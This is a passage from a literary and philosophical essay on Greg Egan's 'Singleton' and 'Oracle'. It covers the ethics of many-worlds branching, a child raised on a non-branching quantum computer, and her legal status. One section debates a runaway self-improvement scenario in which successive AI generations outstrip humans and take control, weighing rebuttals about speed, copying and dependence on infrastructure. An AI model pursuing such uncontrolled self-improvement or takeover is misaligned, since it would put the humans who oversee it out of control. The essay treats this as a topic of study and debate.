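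Price concludes that rationality can't settle the matter, because under many-worlds the people in other branches are real, and a person can have preferences about anything real. Wallace's axioms describe someone who cares about branches in proportion to their weight, but a person who starts out with different concerns need not accept them. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) argues that weight is objective probability, but still cites the Bondi case as a reason to doubt that splitting is free of "moral conundrums".

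For everyday decisions, caring about future selves in proportion to the weight of their branches remains the only worked-out policy that leads to sensible choices. Price's objection is strongest when a choice would leave a few future selves very badly off.

### Duties and feelings

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argued in a 2021 blog post that many-worlds destroys the roughly half of ethics that depends on consequences and may seriously damage the rest. He reasoned that total reality is the same whatever anyone does, so preventing an evil only changes which branch a person ends up in.

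This overlooks the fact that a decision is part of the physical process that gives the branches their weights. It doesn't just move a person to a branch that was already there. Pruss could answer that this process was determined as well. But every act in a deterministic single world is also determined, and a compatibilist wouldn't conclude that preventing evil there is pointless. Pruss describes himself as an incompatibilist, so this reply probably wouldn't satisfy him.

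Pruss's argument about duties is harder to answer. A woman is deciding whether to comfort someone who is suffering or insult them. If she continues into every branch, she will do both. If the people in the branches are new people, she will do neither, and two descendants will act in her place. Pruss finds more room for duty in a theory on which each body has infinitely many minds and each mind follows one branch, but only if a mind can somehow control which branch it follows. He notes that this is not the most prominent version of many-worlds.

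Carroll thinks duties are unaffected, because an act that breaks a moral rule breaks it however many worlds there are. He is right about what the rules require, but Pruss is asking whether anyone can keep them. Finney's answer doesn't help much either. It makes sense to reduce the weight of the branches in which children die, but a duty never to insult a suffering person seems to require more than a low weight for the branches in which you do.

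The Qusp would make a difference here. The outside world can still split a singleton, so she may not act well in every world, but she never both does her duty and fails to do it in identical circumstances.

Some people accept that many-worlds leaves decisions unchanged but think it should affect how we feel about our lives, which is a question about virtue and character. Someone choosing between two good careers may regret the choice less if another self gets the other career. Someone with cancer may take comfort in being well in branches with a great deal of weight. But the same facts make Ben feel worse. If an unlucky person may take comfort from better branches, it is hard to tell a lucky person not to be troubled by worse ones. Helen, who has had far worse luck than her father, finds no such consolation.

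### What the Qusp would change

Suppose that a person who sees someone being beaten helps in branches with a total weight of 0.6 and walks away in the rest, and that a rescue has a value of 10 and a failure to help has a value of 0. Thinking carefully beforehand about what she owes to strangers and how much danger she is in could raise the weight of helping to 0.95. A singleton in the same situation puts all the weight on one act.

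| Mind | Weight: helps | Weight: walks away | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 |
| After reflection | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| Singleton who helps | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Singleton who walks away | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Qusp ensures that the singleton makes the same choice in every branch, but not that the choice is good. If the Qusp's designer knows only that the singleton has a 60 per cent chance of turning out to be one who helps, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, the same as for the ordinary person. Reflection improves the expected outcome with or without a Qusp.

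The result would be different if the Qusp always settled on whichever act the mind leaned towards. A mind that leaned 0.6 towards helping would then always help, raising the value from 6 to 10, but one that leaned 0.6 towards walking away would never help, lowering the value from 4 to 0. Egan doesn't say how the single response emerges, so the story gives no reason to expect an improvement on average.

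Someone could still want a Qusp for reasons that an average leaves out. An ordinary person is certain to abandon the victim in some branches. A singleton has a 60 per cent chance of never abandoning him in that situation, and a 40 per cent chance of always doing so. Someone who can't bear the victim being abandoned in any branch might prefer the singleton's gamble, while someone who wants to be sure that the victim is rescued in at least one branch would prefer the ordinary mind.

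### Splitting decisions on purpose

The second preference leads to the opposite of Ben's project. Carroll describes a phone app called Universe Splitter, which lets users type in two options and sends a request to a laboratory in Switzerland, where a photon meets a partly silvered mirror and goes both ways. One version of the user reads "pepperoni" and the other reads "sausage". Anyone who obeys the app can be sure that at least one version of them has made the better choice and another has made the worse one.

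Wallace reports a more serious motive, which the philosopher Adam Elga has suggested. A person who could succeed as either a physicist or a musician might slightly prefer physics, but like it even better if some of their successors became musicians. Wallace doesn't share the intuition. He points out that people sometimes prefer a coin toss even in a single world because they value a fair procedure, for example when they have one square of chocolate to give to one of two friends. And if the person forgot that their musical career was the result of a deliberate split, they would change back to physics.

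One online proposal applies deliberate splitting to human extinction. Suppose humanity has two possible policies, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of ending in extinction. If a quantum measurement decides between them, humanity follows each policy in half the branches by weight. The chance that humanity survives in at least one half rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

But the expected weight of the branches with survivors is still 50 per cent, and the chance that humanity dies out in at least one half also rises to 75 per cent. Commenters argued that the split would achieve very little. Quantum noise already affects the movement of molecules in cells, and probably the way parents' genes combine, so history already divides into very different courses, and humanity would almost certainly survive in some of them anyway. The proposal's author agreed that this made the idea less exciting,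 though he thought a world saved by such accidents would have to be a strange one. Randomizing is also a disadvantage whenever people have some idea which policy is better.

Francine raises a milder version of Elga's thought on the night she agrees to have Helen. She fears they will rob their daughter of something she might value, "living a billion lives, never being forced to choose between them". Ben answers that Helen can always turn off the shielding once she is old enough to understand. He could have added that Helen will still have countless different futures because of events in the outside world. She would lose only the variety that comes from making different choices in the same situation, and no one experiences that variety, because each successor remembers a single life.

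## How Helen is raised and where her values come from

Ben and Francine choose the hardware that Helen's mind runs on, but almost nothing about the mind itself. In 2031 they leave blood samples at a small laboratory in Switzerland, and Isabelle Schib's group uses their genes to start a simulated human embryo. The simulation covers the whole body, with the finest detail in the brain and nerves. Schib developed it from older models of how tissues take shape, which had also led to software like Zelda the mouse.

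On 14 December the result arrives from Basel over a fibre link, in a transfer of about four hours. From then on the Qusp simulates the growing brain and the thousands of chemical processes that an artificial body can't perform. Helen's bodies eat, breathe and excrete, but have no blood, hormones or immune system. The first five arrive together, in sizes from newborn to eighteen months, and she moves into a larger one as she grows.

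Ben's "cardinal rule" is never to tinker with Helen's mind, and to aim only for the most faithful simulation of ordinary human development. Egan shows the reason for this rule just before the birth, when Francine begs for a day's delay, although she had made Ben promise to refuse if she asked. Ben could stop the Qusp with a code, an option that parents of an ordinary baby don't have. But if they pause their daughter once, he wonders, what will keep them from doing it again whenever they are short of sleep or late for work?

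The rule has exceptions. Helen has backups, and airlines carry Sophie only if someone switches her off for the flight. But nobody edits either girl's character. Helen's parents also choose not to design her to their wishes, whereas in Egan's earlier novel *Diaspora*, software creates children partly in their parents' image, partly according to the parents' wishes and partly by chance.

Helen's values come from her genes and her experience. Her parents influence them as any parents do, by the company they keep, the school they find and the example they set. They would rather she stayed at home on the day of the school protest in 2041, but Helen says she won't let the protesters tell her what to do. When an old man in the crowd spits in her face, she still refuses to go back to the car. This is a little like what her father did in the alley at eighteen, but he doesn't tell her about that for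 another nine years, so the story can't have influenced her. She may have inherited his temperament or learned from living with him, and Egan doesn't separate the two.

A method like this produces the human range of characters, including bad ones. Jake Holder, who later holds Helen captive, also grew from human genes through a human childhood. The method also depends on the simulation being accurate. Schib has some evidence that it is, since Sophie took a battery of psychological tests at four. But if a flaw in the model had damaged Helen's mind, a strict rule against tinkering would have stopped her parents from repairing it.

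### A licence instead of rights

At dinner in São Paulo in 2029, Ben's colleague Jun says he wouldn't raise a child with no legal rights, because she could end up as somebody's property when her parents die. Ben expects some country to pass citizenship laws within ten or twenty years, and Jun responds by asking how long the United States took to free its slaves.

Until such laws exist, Schib's contract has to take their place. Her group licenses three adai a year. Tens of thousands of people apply, and an agency that normally handles adoptions assesses about a hundred couples through interviews, personality tests and imagined scenarios. Schib can visit and inspect throughout the guardianship. If the parents break the terms, she can revoke the licence and take charge of the child.

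These safeguards protect Helen from bad parents but not from anybody else, and they make Schib both the creator of the adai and the judge of their welfare. They also distort the parents' decisions a little. On the morning of the protest, Ben worries about what Schib, who is staying with them, will think, and Francine has to tell him to forget about pleasing Schib.

The law treats Helen as property. Francine, assessing the danger that day, says it would be assault if the protesters touched the parents but theft if they dragged Helen away. Helen has no right to a state education, and some private schools turned her down, saying their insurance would class her as hazardous machinery.

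In Europe, a parliamentary committee is considering a proposal to grant personhood to any system that contains and acts on a significant amount of the information in human DNA. Opponents ask whether a protein database would then be a person. A more serious difficulty is that the test depends on ancestry, so a conscious program with no human genes behind it would not qualify. In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, Egan worried that people might create conscious software without realizing it and cause it a great deal of suffering.

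### What the upbringing costs Helen

Helen learns about the Qusp from the internet, a few days after the protest. Ben had rehearsed the explanation many times, but he had always imagined that she would be older and that hundreds of other adai would have Qusps. Nobody has followed his example. He tells her that a Qusp is like a different kind of engine in a car, and that hers is newer and better. She points out that none of the other adai have one, and he realizes he can't explain why the younger ones don't. She asks if she can have whatever Sophie has when she next changes bodies, and he tells her to go to sleep.

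Puberty makes things worse. Helen's body has no use for hormones, but the Qusp simulates their effects on her brain because a human adolescent would have them. Ben admits this sometimes seemed like torture. From the age of thirteen, she argues with her parents about everything. She tells Ben she is only an instrument to him, "Daddy's little silver bullet", made to end his fears. He offers to switch off the shielding, and she refuses because that would let him off too easily.

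Ben lies awake thinking of all the parents who have had children to work the fields or save a marriage. He knows this is a lame defence, since other people's selfish motives don't excuse his own. Helen's accusation is largely true of how she came to exist, but much less true of how Ben and Francine treat her afterwards. Ben wanted a child whose choices would not split across many worlds long before there was a particular child to love, and Francine wanted back the girl she had lost.

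At fifteen, Helen digs the locator beacon out of her body, leaves a note telling her parents not to look for her, and doesn't come home from school. She hitchhikes from state to state and takes casual work from people who don't ask for identification. She later says fruit picking was the best. Ben and Francine search for years without publicity, because they fear drawing the wrong kind of attention to her.

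Holder finds Helen in a camp under a bridge and wants her because there is somebody inside the machine. At the dinner in 2029, Carlos had said that nobody would create an adai to use as a slave, because ordinary software is more obedient and human beings are cheaper, but Holder didn't have to create one. When Ben reaches her, she tells him she thought he had given up on her and started again from a backup. A human runaway may also fear that her parents have stopped looking, but not that they have replaced her with an earlier copy.

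### Helen's verdict

On the drive north, after Ben has told her about the alley and apologized, Helen asks whether he is sorry she was born. He says no. She then responds separately to the things he blames himself for, pointing out that Holder, not Ben, put her on the barge, that men like Holder also prey on flesh-and-blood people, and that an ordinary daughter might have run away too.

Helen thinks Ben saw "a spark of good" in himself and wanted to protect it. "I'm not that spark," she tells him, "but that doesn't matter." Although she rejects the purpose he had for her, she knows who she is and what her choices are, and she is glad he gave her that.

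Her verdict is limited evidence, because she gives it to her tearful father days after her rescue and has never lived any other way. But she also argues for it. Almost everyone who ever lived believed they had a single history, and human psychology and morality developed under that belief. If the belief is false, people must either change their idea of who they are or change their bodies to make the belief true. Helen would rather "tinker with our physical nature". She grew up under a rule against tinkering, but she recommends it for everybody as a way to keep human values as they are.

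She therefore plans to get an education first, in "a million different things", and eventually to take the Qusp to the branches where nobody has invented it. Ben had hoped only that a small portion of humanity's descendants would escape splitting. He tells her that travel between branches would be far harder than anything he has done, and she asks him to give her time. Her aim clearly owes a lot to her father, but he never gave it to her and doesn't think it practical.

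### The visitor in "Oracle"

In "Oracle", Egan's companion story, a machine named Helen has learned to travel between branches. She arrives in England in the late 1950s and frees Robert Stoney, a mathematician closely modelled on Alan Turing, from a cage where the secret service is holding him because he is gay. She teaches him physics from a century in the future, which he uses to help other scientists with medical scanners, vaccines and hardier crops.

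Any intervention Helen makes affects a whole ribbon of neighbouring histories. If she reached back to the 1930s, the ribbon would overlap with her own past, so she can't prevent the Second World War in any branch she knows how to reach. She is horrified when Stoney asks whether she killed his guards. When he wonders how she can stand knowing that every kind of humiliation happens to somebody in some branch, she answers, "I don't bear it. I change it."

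Helen tells Stoney that she doesn't split when she makes a choice, and that he could take the same form if he wanted to. The story ends with a similar offer to Jack Hamilton, a Christian author who resembles C. S. Lewis. Hamilton has refused Stoney's help, and his wife has died of cancer. A younger-looking version of him arrives from a branch where he accepted the help and his wife lived. The visitor invites Hamilton to join her, and says that while they are touching Hamilton can't be divided, so his choice will count. Hamilton refuses. The Helen of "Singleton" wants people to have the power to make their own choices, and some of them will use it to turn her down.

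"Singleton" can naturally be read as the childhood of the Helen who visits Stoney in "Oracle". The two characters share a name, dark eyes, a mission and a mind that doesn't branch, and the century of physics between the visitor and Stoney would put her origin around the 2050s. However, "Oracle" never says that she is Ben's daughter, and never mentions her parents or a Qusp.

### The argument over runaway self-improvement

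Ben's colleague Maria, who calls the planned child a "Frankenchild", has a different worry from Jun's. She says that once software has its own goals, the first generation will make the next one better, faster and smarter, the second will do even more, and before long people will be like ants to the software.

Carlos objects to Maria's ant analogy. He says an analogy can describe something that doesn't exist, and he offers to meet her at the place where "the south pole is like the equator". His logic is sound and doesn't depend on anything Egan invented, but it shows only that the comparison proves nothing. He doesn't answer Maria's main argument, which is about a process in which each generation improves the next.

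Ben says that the Qusp runs no faster than a brain, and that even if someone could speed it up, an adai would be no better at it than a human engineer. Schib's group has only moved human development into another medium, without improving it. The adai should therefore have the same advantage over their parents that other children have, one more generation's worth of experience. Jun adds immortality as another advantage, and Ben concedes it.

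These replies depend heavily on how Egan set up the story. The speed limit comes from the Qusp's shielding, so it applies to Helen and probably not to Sophie or the other adai. The human plan of development limits only machines that follow it, and another group could build a mind on a different plan. Ben also ignores copying. If an adai grew up to be an excellent engineer, someone could run a thousand copies of her from her backups.

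Egan holds a similar view outside fiction. In a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford, he said that people who think a self-rewriting AI would very probably become all-powerful are "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". He suspects that any mind capable of abstract reasoning can eventually understand whatever another mind can, just as his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He makes one exception, for responding to outside events in real time. This exception is large, because a much slower mind could understand everything its rival did and still lose every contest with it.

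The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, criticizes Maria's kind of argument without assuming human speed. She argues that self-improvement has to succeed at every step, and that better programming doesn't automatically bring the social and practical skills a machine would need to take control. The machine would still depend on mines, ports and power grids, and on the people who run them. This is a good reason to doubt that programming skill alone would be enough, but it is weaker against machines that are improving at many things at once. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Ben's replies don't apply to these systems, because none of them grew from a simulated embryo.

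### Other ways to raise a machine

The idea of raising a machine as a child goes back at least to Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and so fairly easy to program. Helen inherits much more than this, since she begins as a complete human embryo. Turing also expected the experimenter to try one child machine after another and keep the changes that helped it learn. He joked that the other children at school would make fun of the machine, and Helen's first school fails her partly because of bullies.

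In "Oracle", Stoney defends a version of Turing's idea in a televised debate with Hamilton. He asks the audience to imagine a child who grows up in a world of water and mist and never learns to count on her fingers. She would lack our certainty that three take away one is two, but nobody would say she had no soul. He argues that a computer that has only received instructions is even more deprived. Stoney thinks a machine needs something like our inborn tools for learning, and then the freedom to learn by trial and error.

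He is also studying what makes parents accept their young, a problem that Francine will face. He wants to understand this before anyone builds a thinking machine and feels an urge to strangle it, so he has built a mechanical baby hamster that a real mother will nurse. When Helen first moves, Ben thinks he sees Francine about to recoil. Then Helen cries, and Francine weeps with joy.

Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" follows caretakers who raise "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world and visit the physical one in a robot suit. As Stinson describes it, the main danger they face is neglect. The platform they run on loses popularity, and their code doesn't work on the one that replaces it. A company wants to use digients as sexual partners that respond like people but have no claim on anyone. One caretaker, Ana, concludes that twenty years' worth of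 common sense takes twenty years to teach, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

Current AI systems are evidence against Ana's view, since they have acquired a great deal of common sense from text without twenty years of experience. Stinson's claim that chatbots only mash together old content is also out of date. Her suggestion about adolescence holds up better. She says that if people have raised an AI well, there may come a time to let it make its own decisions, and it might deserve that right. Ben and Francine reach this point early, on the morning of the protest, when Francine says they should respect Helen's decision if they can keep her safe.

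AI companies now do what Ben's rule forbids. Anthropic, for example, has written what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and trains the models towards that description. The philosopher Will MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the character of AI systems is among the most important and most neglected influences on how the arrival of superintelligence will go. He would give them helpful social drives without promoting one moral view. Ben can leave Helen's character alone because human development will give her one, and because she is just one child. A language model has no such development, and its character affects everyone who uses it.

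### How readers have used the story

"Singleton" reached the shortlist for a British Science Fiction Association award in 2003, but its account of upbringing has had little influence. Stinson's essay on AI and parenting doesn't mention the story. Critics have been more interested in identity and free will. In 2014, Karen Burnham discussed it with Egan's "Axiomatic" and "Mister Volition" in *The New York Review of Science Fiction*. She remarked that not everyone is as relaxed as Egan about moving a mind out of an organic brain, or as worried about the morality of many-worlds, but she praised him for examining both in depth.

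The blog SFF Remembrance calls raising an AI the story's main action and notes that Helen is not an evil machine run amok. It also claims that the Qusp lets her consider decisions at a speed humans can't comprehend, which contradicts what Ben tells Maria. Short SF Reviews had just covered stories about how an AI learns, and it contrasts them with "Singleton" because Egan based his story on quantum physics, not language models. It finds the long lead-up to the ending only half interesting.
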